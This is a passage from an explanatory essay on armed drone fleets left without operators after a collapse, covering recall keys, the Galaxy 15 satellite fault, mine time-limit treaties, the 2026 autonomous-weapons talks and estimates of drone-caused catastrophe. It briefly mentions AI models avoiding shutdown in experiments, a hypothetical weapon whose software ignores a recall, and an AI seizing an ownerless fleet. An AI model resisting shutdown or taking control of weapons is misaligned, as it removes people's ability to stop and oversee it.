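Survivors who needed that fuel would want the drones grounded, and the safest way to ground them would be to recall them. A recall would require a working channel, a valid key, someone authorized to use it and machines that carried out the command, and a collapse can remove any of these.

### What a recall needs

Radio contact with the drones depends on electricity and antenna height. A handheld radio might reach a drone a few kilometres away, but the patrol covers forty kilometres of river, and hills would hide much of it from anyone without a tall mast. Some military radios also change frequency about a hundred times a second in a secret pattern, and a transmitter is little use to someone who doesn't know it. If the drones turn off their receivers to save power, somebody has to keep repeating the message until the receivers are on again.

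Survivors would find the key harder to replace than the transmitter. In a typical modern system, the operator signs each message with a private key, and the machine checks the signature with a matching public key. A captured drone contains only the public key, which can't be used to sign messages. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, so a computer that tried a trillion a second would need about five billion billion years on average to guess the right one. The engineers' plan in *Horizon Zero Dawn*, to leave a machine working on the encryption, would fail against a sound key of this length. Replaying a recorded recall command would also fail in a well-designed system, because each message carries a counter and the machine rejects any number it has already seen.

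Someone who has the key may not be authorized to use it. Suppose a sergeant finds it in the barracks safe. The procedure may require a code from a second officer, who may be dead. If she can act alone, she has to judge whether the war is over, and shutting the machines down too early could let an enemy cross the river. Two successor governments might also each hold a copy of the key, and one could relaunch the fleet after the other grounded it.

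Finally, the machine has to obey the recall. Colijn and Podar describe a hypothetical unit with orders to "defend at all costs" whose software ignores a recall because it conflicts with that objective. Designers can avoid this by wiring the recall to bypass the mission software. AI models have sometimes avoided being shut down in experiments, but in the weapons now in service, a recall is more likely to fail because of an ordinary fault. Such a fault has already stopped a television satellite from responding to commands.

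### Galaxy 15

On 5 April 2010, the satellite Galaxy 15 stopped responding to its operator, Intelsat, but its transmitters stayed on. Intelsat had working ground stations, valid codes and undisputed authority. Its engineers sent well over 100,000 commands without success. In May they tried to force a shutdown by overloading the satellite's transmitting equipment with a strong signal, but this also failed.

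Galaxy 15 drifted east along the orbit that television satellites share. It was still receiving and rebroadcasting signals on the usual frequencies, so it could interfere with each satellite it passed, and other companies had to plan around it. It kept its solar panels pointed at the Sun for months longer than the engineers had expected. In December it lost its orientation, and on the 23rd its battery ran flat. The loss of power restarted the unit that handled commands, and the satellite began responding to them again. Intelsat later returned it to service. A static discharge had probably caused the fault.

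The satellite kept running on solar power for more than eight months after its operators lost control of it, in orbit, where there was no weather and nobody could disconnect its power. A drone would probably not last as long, but the case weakens the assumption that surviving operators who still have their codes can always stop a machine.

The Galaxy 15 case also shows that a restart can fix a machine that has stopped responding to commands, just as one would have corrected the Patriot's clock at Dhahran. Designers can make restarts automatic with a simple circuit that cuts the power whenever the main computer fails to send an expected signal. But Intelsat regained control of Galaxy 15 only because it was still sending commands when the satellite restarted. An abandoned drone would receive no commands after restarting, so what it did next would depend on its lost-link behaviour.

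### Keys, survivors and armed groups

If an army left the control channel open, survivors would not need to find a key, but anyone with a transmitter could command the fleet. In 2009, American officials found that Iraqi militants had been using software that cost about $26 to record unencrypted video from Predator drones. There was no evidence that the militants could steer the aircraft. Some consumer drones were much easier to take over. In 2013, the programmer Samy Kamkar released software that let one small drone find others of a popular model in flight, disconnect their owners and take control of them.

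The UN human rights office has warned that weapons which target people could reach armed groups and criminal organisations unless states prohibit them (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). A collapse would make it easier for these groups to get the weapons, since nobody would be guarding the depots.

An armed group might get past the encryption by finding people who know the system. American troops disabled 73 aircraft at Kabul airport before they left in August 2021, but the Taliban had captured others elsewhere and got some of them flying with help from pilots and mechanics who had served the previous government. A militia that found the patrol drone's technicians might get the key, the spare batteries and the knowledge of how to fit them.

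A captured fleet, unlike an abandoned one, has an operator who can call it off, strike a bargain or be arrested. But this operator will also charge the batteries, reload the missiles and update the target list. On the river, the abandoned drones stop within about four days, whereas a militia with diesel could keep some flying for a year. With most short-lived machines, a takeover is therefore probably worse for survivors than abandonment. But if a fleet recharges itself and attacks whatever it finds, survivors might prefer even a bad operator to none.

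Designers can reduce the risk of locking survivors out without letting everyone in. One method, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, splits a key into shares so that a set number of them can rebuild it and any fewer reveal nothing about it. Suppose each custodian has a 30 per cent chance of surviving and being reachable after a collapse, and a 5 per cent chance of giving what they hold to the wrong people. If one custodian holds the whole key, the chance of a proper recall is 30 per cent and the chance of a theft is 5 per cent. If ten custodians hold shares and any three can rebuild the key, the chance that at least three can be reached rises to 62 per cent, and the chance that at least three give their shares to the wrong people falls to about 1 per cent.

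These invented figures assume that the custodians' fates are independent, which would not be true if all ten worked in the same capital. Hunger and threats would also raise the 5 per cent figure after a collapse, perhaps by a lot. Still, splitting the key improves both access for legitimate operators and security against attackers, which neither stronger encryption nor an open channel does.

Another method is a separate key that can only land and disarm the machines. An armed group that stole it could ground the fleet but not attack with it, so the army could risk giving copies to more people, perhaps including a neutral body abroad. The army would object that an enemy who obtained one copy could ground every drone on the night of an attack. This objection is strong during a war but much weaker for a fleet in storage or on guard after a ceasefire.

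Survivors without a key can still cut off the power. The patrol drones must land on known pads every four hours to recharge, so wrecking the generator would stop them as reliably as a signed message. This would be dangerous if the drones attack people, and it wouldn't stop a machine that charges from sunlight in a different field each day.

### Devices that need no recall

Designers can also build in a limit that works without receiving any message. The simplest is a timer. A timer that starts at launch ends only one flight, and if it restarts whenever the drone lands to charge, the patrol could continue indefinitely as a series of four-hour flights. A fixed calendar date for shutdown avoids this, as long as the clock keeps time when the battery is flat.

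An area limit confines a machine but doesn't stop it, so only people outside the boundary are safer. The limit also works only if the machine can determine its location.

Self-destruction removes the weapon, including explosive that a child might find. But it depends on a detonator or some other mechanism working after weeks of heat, damp and vibration, and it is dangerous when it happens. Self-deactivation has the advantage of relying on something running out, such as a battery, which tends to happen in neglected machines anyway. An electrically fired mine with a dead battery still contains explosive, but stepping on it should no longer set it off.

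The 1996 mines protocol to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons defines self-deactivation as the "irreversible exhaustion" of a component essential to the weapon. A solar-powered drone's rechargeable battery would not qualify, because the panels could recharge it. A designer could instead run the firing circuit from a small sealed battery with no connection to the panels, so that after a few months the drone could no longer fire, even if it could still fly.

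### Time limits already in law

The oldest rules of this kind date from 1907, when a conference at The Hague adopted a convention on contact mines at sea. Drifting mines had sunk merchant ships during and after the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05. The convention's first article covers three weapons, and the 1996 protocol later added rules of this kind for land mines.

| Weapon | When it must become harmless | Failures allowed |
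|---|---|---|
| Unanchored contact mine (1907) | Within one hour after the person who laid it ceases to control it | None stated |
| Anchored contact mine (1907) | As soon as it breaks loose from its mooring | None stated |
| Torpedo (1907) | When it has missed its mark | None stated |
| Remotely delivered anti-personnel mine (1996) | By self-destruction within 30 days | 10% |
| The same mine, with its backup | By 120 days | 1 in 1,000 |

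The one-hour rule nearly covers the case of an abandoned machine, because the hour starts when somebody loses control of the weapon. An equivalent rule for drones would disarm each one an hour after its last valid message. Article 7 seriously weakened the original rule by applying the convention only if every country in the war was a party, so one small country that had not joined could release all the others from it.

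The figures in the 1996 protocol's technical annex apply to "remotely delivered" mines, meaning those that artillery fires or aircraft drop, which should include those that drones now scatter. They also apply to anti-personnel mines laid by hand outside areas that soldiers mark, fence and monitor. Inside such areas, an army may use mines with no timer if it clears them before it leaves. But the army need not guard or clear the field if enemy action has forced it out and makes compliance impossible. So the mines most likely to be abandoned can lawfully be ones that never switch themselves off.

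The protocol is looser still for anti-vehicle mines. It requires self-destruction or a similar device only "to the extent feasible", with no figures. A patrol drone that hunts tanks is more like an anti-vehicle mine than an anti-personnel one.

### A million weapons at one in a thousand

If an army released a million weapons that only just met the 1996 standard, up to 100,000 would fail to destroy themselves in the first 30 days, and up to 1,000 would still work after 120 days. The backup would therefore have to disable 99 of every 100 weapons that failed to destroy themselves.

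A thousand working mines spread over a whole country would be a small fraction of the number armies have left in Cambodia. A thousand armed drones carrying two missiles each could make 2,000 attacks, though most would need to find power first. At the 10 per cent monthly loss used earlier as an illustration, wear alone would also have put about a third of the drones out of action by then.

Real weapons have often performed worse than their makers promised. American forces used nearly 118,000 self-destructing mines in the Gulf War of 1991. The Pentagon put the failure rate of such mines at about one in 10,000, which would mean about a dozen failed to self-destruct. Congressional auditors reported in 2002 that a contractor had found well over a thousand in one sector of Kuwait. This suggests the Pentagon's estimate was too low, but the number found was still far below the treaty's 10 per cent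 limit, and flat batteries had probably disabled most of those mines.

Israel's M85 bomblet is a less reassuring comparison. It should explode on landing and has a self-destruct device in case it doesn't. Tests had suggested that about 1 per cent would fail. *M85: An Analysis of Reliability* (2007), by Colin King, Ove Dullum and Grethe Østern, examined 2006 strikes on southern Lebanon and put the field failure rate at about 10 per cent. Bomblets are only a rough guide to drones because they hit the ground hard. But if a fleet of a million missed the 120-day standard by the same factor of ten, 10,000 machines would still be armed.

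Mine timers mostly fail independently, because of a cracked case or a bad battery, but identical drones would share any error in their timer's code. If there is one chance in 1,000 of such an error, the average number of drones left working is again 1,000 in a million, but in practice either none or all of them would be left.

Testing catches random failures much better than shared ones. An army would need about 3,000 trials without a failure to be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate was below one in 1,000. Even then, all the machines could share an error that appears only after a restart in the cold, or on a date the trials didn't cover.

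### The text that experts agreed in September 2026

No treaty sets comparable figures for autonomous weapons in general. States have discussed these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons since agreeing in 2013 to hold informal meetings, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The convention's Group of Governmental Experts met formally for 30 days between 2024 and 2026 to discuss possible elements of an instrument, and adopted its report by consensus on 5 September 2026.

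The group's working draft from the previous December, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), contains most of the ideas that matter for an abandoned fleet. Under the draft, states should limit how long a weapon operates, over what area and how many attacks it can make by itself. They should stop it from significantly changing its mission without human intervention. They should also make sure they can deactivate it in good time "and/or" that it has a mechanism to destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself.

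Because of that "and/or", a weapon with a recall and no timer would satisfy the clause, although the recall would be useless once the people with the key were dead. The draft also sets no deadline or permitted failure rate, so a state could meet it with a time limit of a week or ten years. The rule against a machine changing its own mission would help prevent the runaway learning in "Watchbird", but it would also keep the patrol drone following its April orders.

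Several of these provisions were still in the text in the final week. In a Human Rights Watch statement on 1 September, *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), Bonnie Docherty urged states to keep paragraph 36, which included restrictions on time and space and a provision for deactivating or neutralising a weapon. On the last evening, Türkiye's delegate referred to paragraph 36D, on mission parameters, according to the United Nations' machine-generated transcript.

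The text changed substantially before adoption. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that Russia and the United States, among others, insisted on removing references to design and development, ethical considerations, predictability and reliability. It doesn't list time limits or deactivation among the cuts, so both probably survived. The adopted wording is in the final report, which UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists as CCW/GGE.1/2026/3.

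Removing "design and development" matters more for abandoned machines than for supervised ones, because nobody can add a timer to a drone after its operators have died. The chair had already dropped a paragraph that partly dealt with manufacturing. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), another machine-made transcript, he explained that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while "should" risked weakening duties that states already had.

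The chair put on record an understanding that the definition of an autonomous weapon depends on what a system can do, whatever its makers built it for. That would help because the definition would then cover a drone that normally waits for approval but can attack without it, even if its operators never used that setting while they were in control.

### Whether the rules should bind

The September text is not binding, according to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*. On 21 November the convention's members gave the experts two more years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be legally binding, A News reported. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a treaty by the end of 2026.

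Support for a treaty had grown quickly. Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiating one in September, and Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* put the number at 98 midway through the November conference. But the convention works by consensus, so one objection is enough to block a decision. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* names the United States, Russia and Israel as opponents. (The figure of 163 states that the Red Cross cites is for a UN General Assembly committee resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument.)

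Russia argues that the existing law of war already applies in full to autonomous weapons. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting, the Russian delegate saw no convincing reason for new preventive restrictions. He thought autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war, and that each state should choose its own methods of human control. Türkiye also opposes a binding instrument and does not want "control" to mean constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use.

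Austria replied at the same meeting that separate national approaches could undermine the law, and that another round of discussion without a mandate to negotiate would settle nothing. The ICRC (2026) called for negotiations in 2027. It wants to add rules to the experts' text that would ban autonomous weapons from targeting people directly and limit their other targets to "military objectives by nature". This limit would allow attacks on a tank but not on a petrol station, which is normally a civilian object but can become a lawful target under the present law of war if soldiers use it.

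Autonomous weapons are subject to existing law, as Russia argues, but most of that law governs how people judge an attack, and an abandoned fleet has nobody left to make the judgment. Apart from the rules on mines and torpedoes, it includes few requirements for when a weapon must stop working. After a collapse, no court or inspector would be left to enforce a treaty either, so it could help only through what it had already made manufacturers build.

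Countries seem more willing to accept this kind of rule than a ban. The United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan and Israel have not joined the treaty banning anti-personnel mines, but all six joined the 1996 protocol, with its 30-day and 120-day limits. A similar rule for drones would have to address software timers, because an army could delete one in an afternoon and inspectors might never know. A sealed battery in the firing circuit would be easier to inspect, and an army with a million drones would have to open every one to remove the batteries.

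## Whether abandoned fleets could help to end a civilisation

A million armed drones that nobody can switch off could kill a great many people, but the world has more than eight billion. In 2018, Turchin calculated how many drones it would take to kill everyone, and what they would cost, in an attack that somebody orders deliberately or by mistake. A fleet whose operators have died is smaller, worse placed and aimed at something else, so his figures are most useful as an upper limit.

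### Ten billion drones at $30 each

Turchin starts from a model he calls oversimplified, which assumes a population of ten billion and drones that can each kill only one person because they destroy themselves in doing so. In 2018 the shopping site Alibaba sold small camera drones from $30. At that price, killing everyone would cost $300 billion if every drone worked perfectly and found a victim, not counting the cost of delivery or of getting past defences. He considers this too much even for a superpower.

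He then estimates what a superpower might pay. The largest weapons projects cost over $100 billion over several years, so he takes $100 billion as the ceiling, which allows $10 for each drone. He expects mass production to lower the price further. According to the cost calculator he uses, making a thousand times as many of something cuts the unit cost to a seventh, or by about 18 per cent with each doubling. A drone that costs a little under $10 in bulk would then cost about $1.30.

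Only the $30 is an observed price, and it was for an unarmed drone. The ceiling is a guess about politics, and one death per drone is a simplification. Turchin also relied on a forecast that shops would sell 67 million consumer drones in 2021. Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke (2023), in *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk*, put sales in 2020 at about five million, so the industry he imagined scaling up was less than a tenth of the size he assumed.

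The drones would also be hard to deliver. By Turchin's figures, a billion drones of 100 grams each would weigh 100,000 tonnes, and only large cargo ships could carry them. Ten billion would weigh a million tonnes. He suggests that small fuel engines could give drones a range of 1,000 kilometres, but the tiny engine he cites cost $345, over thirty times his budget for a whole drone.

### His conditions and his 1 per cent

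Turchin turns the usual objections to his scenario into conditions for it:

- Drones cost less than $10 each, and perhaps less than $1.
- They can travel more than 1,000 kilometres, possibly aboard larger drones.
- They outnumber the protected targets and can find holes in defences.
- A cold war, a world war or widespread state failure leads somebody to build huge fleets, and then an order, a hacker or a mistake turns them on civilians.
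- Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, arrives at least several years after cheap drones can steer themselves.

He puts the chance of extinction by drones alone at about 1 per cent. This is a judgement, and he gives no calculation or time period for it. His scenario requires a delay in advanced AI, very large stockpiles and an accidental order to attack everyone. If each of these events had a 22 per cent chance, the combined chance would be about 1 per cent. At 10 per cent each it would be 0.1 per cent, and at 40 per cent each it would be 6 per cent, so fairly small disagreements about each event can change the result more than sixtyfold.

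Turchin thinks drones are much more likely to contribute to a collapse that has several causes, such as a world war. Nuclear weapons would destroy cities and bunkers, engineered diseases would reach remote places, and drones would kill scattered people with light protection. Humanity could survive the loss of nine people in ten, he writes, but drones might then be "the last straw", or the survivors might lose technologies that they needed. Turchin and Denkenberger, in *Classification of Global Catastrophic Risks Connected with Artificial Intelligence*, also expect drones to add to instability more than to cause a catastrophe by themselves. (The two papers share an author, so they count as one opinion more than two.)

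### What the war in Ukraine does to the numbers

Armed drones have turned out to cost far more than $10. Choussat (2026), a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, puts the price of the small explosive drones that pilots in Ukraine steer through a camera at about $500. A module that lets such a drone finish its attack after losing contact costs about $500 more. He adds that, for some types, three quarters of the drones never reach their targets.

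| Assumptions | Price per drone | Drones needed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turchin's starting point | $30 | 10 billion | $300 billion |
| His ceiling | $10 | 10 billion | $100 billion |
| His mass-production price | $1.30 | 10 billion | $13 billion |
| Drone and module at 2026 prices | $1,000 | 10 billion | $10 trillion |
| The same, with three in four lost | $1,000 | 40 billion | $40 trillion |

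The last total is about fifteen years of world military spending at the 2024 level. Turchin's learning curve doesn't make the plan affordable either, because a fall in price from $500 to $10 would take about twenty doublings of production, or a millionfold increase. The comparison is a little unfair to him, because the drones in Ukraine have to damage vehicles as well as people. A drone built only to attack unprotected people could be smaller and cheaper, but its price would still have to fall a long way.

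Drone production has grown much faster than experts expected. Maas and colleagues cite a 2019 estimate that the world would buy 2,000 attack drones over the next decade. That estimate was presumably about large military aircraft, and forecasters did not foresee the growth in cheap drones. Ukraine alone planned to buy about 4.5 million small drones in 2025. Even at that rate, ten billion drones would take more than 2,000 years to build, and an army at war uses most of its drones soon after they arrive.

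A smaller catastrophe would take far fewer drones. Maas and colleagues define a global catastrophe as at least a million deaths across several regions within a few years. They concluded in 2023 that drone swarms were unlikely to cause one soon, partly because nobody could make enough of them. That limit has largely gone. If three in four drones were lost and each of the others killed one person, a million deaths would take four million drones, fewer than Ukraine planned to buy in a year.

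However, one death for each drone that arrives is a very high estimate. British officials estimated that about 400,000 Russian soldiers were killed or wounded in 2025. Choussat attributes 80 per cent of casualties in the war as a whole to drones. If that share applied to Russian casualties in 2025, and Ukraine used four million small drones that year, it used about a dozen for each casualty they caused. Many of those casualties survived, so the number of drones per death was higher. Soldiers are harder to hit than civilians on a street, but civilians would soon learn to stay indoors.

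### Scharre, Tegmark and the question of defence

Much of this debate began with *Slaughterbots*, a 2017 short film from the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group. In it, terrorists get hold of tiny drones that recognise faces and kill people with explosives. Paul Scharre answered it the following month in *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), calling the film "very much science fiction".

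Scharre accepted that the technology existed but objected to four assumptions, which Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018) quotes: that governments would mass-produce tiny drones as weapons of mass destruction, that no effective defence exists, that governments cannot keep military weapons away from terrorists, and that terrorists could launch large coordinated attacks. He wrote that the US government was already working on ways to jam, shoot down and ensnare small drones, and that chicken wire would stop the ones in the film.

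Max Tegmark, Stuart Russell and two colleagues replied in January 2018. *The Perils Of Loitering Ord(i)nances* (2018) reproduces their main argument, that a few people can launch "essentially unlimited numbers" of weapons if nobody has to supervise each one. They pointed out that the Switchblade, a small American drone designed to kill people, was already in mass production. According to Turchin, they also argued that nations have reasons to build large drone armies and that small drones are hard to defend against.

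The war in Ukraine supports part of each side's argument. Scharre was right that defences would stop most drones, and Ukraine now hangs nets over miles of road, a large-scale version of his chicken wire. But jamming fails against a drone that trails a fibre-optic cable or steers itself. Choussat argues that nets leave gaps, that buildings block the electrical pulses meant to burn out a drone's circuits, and that a city has to install its defences before an attack. The evidence since 2017 favours Tegmark and his colleagues on the question of protecting a whole city.

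The evidence still favours Scharre on whether anybody would build drones for mass killing. *Drones* (2024), a post on a technology blog, estimates that the war has made precision attacks ten to a hundred times cheaper without producing slaughterbots. Three years after the film, a critic in the forum thread *Lethal autonomous weapons systems are an early test for AGI safety* noted that nobody seemed to be developing such drones in public, and took this as a sign that they were not so easy to build or so useful. The strike on Zaporizhzhia weakens the claim that nobody was developing them, since Russia's drones there probably did aim themselves, though their target was a petrol station.

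States also have other ways to kill on this scale. Anthony Aguirre, one of the four who answered Scharre, estimates the cost of a drone attack in *Why those who care about catastrophic and existential risk should care about autonomous weapons*. He assumes $100 a drone, doubles that to cover delivery, and assumes half the drones succeed, which gives $400 a death, or $40 million for 100,000 deaths. Maas and colleagues compare this with estimates of $18 million to $53 million for a North Korean nuclear warhead, and judge swarms somewhat less cost-effective than existing weapons of mass destruction. With the 2026 figures of $1,000 a drone and one in four arriving, Aguirre's method gives $8,000 a death, or $800 million for 100,000 deaths. Maas and colleagues consider the use of AI in and around nuclear weapons considerably more dangerous than swarms.

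Scharre's worries have moved in a similar direction. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, he raised the possibility of a "flash war", in which automated systems react to one another too fast for people to control the escalation. Drones could help to start such a war, and it could kill their operators.

### The objection that superintelligence matters more

Some people who work on AI safety regard autonomous weapons as a distraction from superintelligence. Turchin partly agrees, so one of his conditions is that superintelligence is delayed. But his three-line program can run without superintelligence, so a drone disaster could come first. Aguirre adds that an agreement on autonomous weapons would give governments practice for harder agreements about AI.

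The objection is a strong argument about where to spend money and effort, but a greater danger elsewhere doesn't make drones any safer. The objection also has little bearing on abandonment, since an AI system that took over an ownerless fleet would become its operator.

### What changes when nobody is in command

Turchin, Aguirre and Choussat mostly discuss attackers who intend to kill large numbers of people. Such an attacker would spread the drones across the population and release them at the same time. If operators instead die during an ordinary war, their drones are left near front lines, bases and borders, with target lists chosen for that war.

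Most of the drones that Ukraine and Russia build would do nothing if abandoned, because they stay in boxes until a crew fits a battery and launches them, and then they fly for about fifteen minutes. Only machines that can wait or recharge would threaten anybody a month later. If an army left 100,000 self-charging drones with two missiles each, they could make at most 200,000 attacks. If every missile killed one person, the attacks would kill about one person in 40,000 worldwide, or one in 200 if they all fell on a country of 40 million. Losing one person in 200 would be terrible, but it would not end a civilisation.

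The exception is a fleet that has already received an order to attack everyone. Turchin and Denkenberger list a wrong command to a robotic army as one route to catastrophe. The command would stay in force after the people who gave it died, but their deaths would not add any drones. The fleet would already have to be enormous, so all of Turchin's conditions would still apply.

### Roads, fields, ports and power stations

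A disaster can also become permanent because the survivors fail to rebuild. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) treats this failure as a separate step and argues that anyone who predicts extinction or irreversible collapse must explain why recovery would fail. An abandoned fleet seems more likely to do harm by hindering recovery than by killing large numbers of people. This is an inference from minefields, sieges and the war in Ukraine, as there seems to be no published model of how ownerless drones would affect recovery.

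The main reason to expect a large effect is that many people depend on a few places, and a small risk can keep workers away from them. If 100 workers travelled to a power station 250 days a year, and drones killed one worker per thousand journeys, 25 would die in a year, a quarter of the staff. Most of the others would stop coming long before then, and half a million people might lose their electricity. The river fleet's 24 missiles would be nearly enough to kill that many workers, provided the drones could recharge themselves.

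Something like this has already happened with drones flown by human pilots. A UN commission of inquiry reported in 2025 that Russian drones had killed nearly 150 civilians in and around the Ukrainian city of Kherson and had attacked ambulances. Thousands of people left. Choussat expects the same in a city full of idle drones, which would cut survivors off from food and medical help for weeks until the batteries died.

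A fleet's targets from an old war could also include what survivors need most. Maas and colleagues describe "pinch points" in the world economy, such as narrow shipping canals and the regions that grow most of the grain, where an attack could cause shocks far away. They are discussing deliberate attacks, which they doubt would kill a million people. But armies also defend such places, so a fleet left guarding a port against an enemy navy might keep out grain ships.

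Even a short-lived fleet could do lasting damage at the wrong moment. American nuclear power stations typically store about a week's diesel for their emergency generators. If drones kept fuel trucks away for a fortnight during a blackout, a reactor could overheat and contaminate land for decades. If drones kept farmers from planting in spring, those farmers would lose a year's crop, and the world usually stores only three or four months' supply of grain.

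Fear might also keep a road closed after the fleet had become harmless, because survivors on the riverbank could not tell whether a drone overhead had two missiles left or none.

The effect would probably be smaller. At the 10 per cent monthly loss used earlier, only 8 per cent of a fleet would be left after two years. People who survived could also move away from the machines. After the First World War, France closed about 1,200 square kilometres of its worst battlefields, roughly 0.2 per cent of the country, and farmed most of the rest. Survivors of a general collapse would lack the working government and allies that France had, but there would be fewer of them and they would need less land.

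Aguirre points out that drones, unlike other weapons of mass destruction, would leave territory fairly undamaged and quickly habitable. He warns that this makes conquest more attractive, but it would also help survivors once the drones had stopped. Restarting an abandoned power station is much easier than rebuilding one that a missile has destroyed, and grounded drones would supply batteries, motors and solar panels.

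The strongest reason to doubt that abandoned fleets could help to end a civilisation is that something else must already have killed or scattered their operators. A nuclear war or pandemic severe enough to do that across several continents would also have killed farmers, engineers and doctors, and drones would add little to the shortage of skilled people. The drones' effect would be easier to notice after a milder collapse, in which enough skilled people survived to restart a region but the drones kept them from getting to work safely.

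Abandoned fleets of the kind armies could build now might delay recovery in some regions by months, or perhaps a year or two. They probably wouldn't prevent it everywhere, because a civilisation can restart from any large region that the fleets don't reach. That estimate would be too low for machines that could replace their own losses, or for fleets stationed around many nuclear plants at once.
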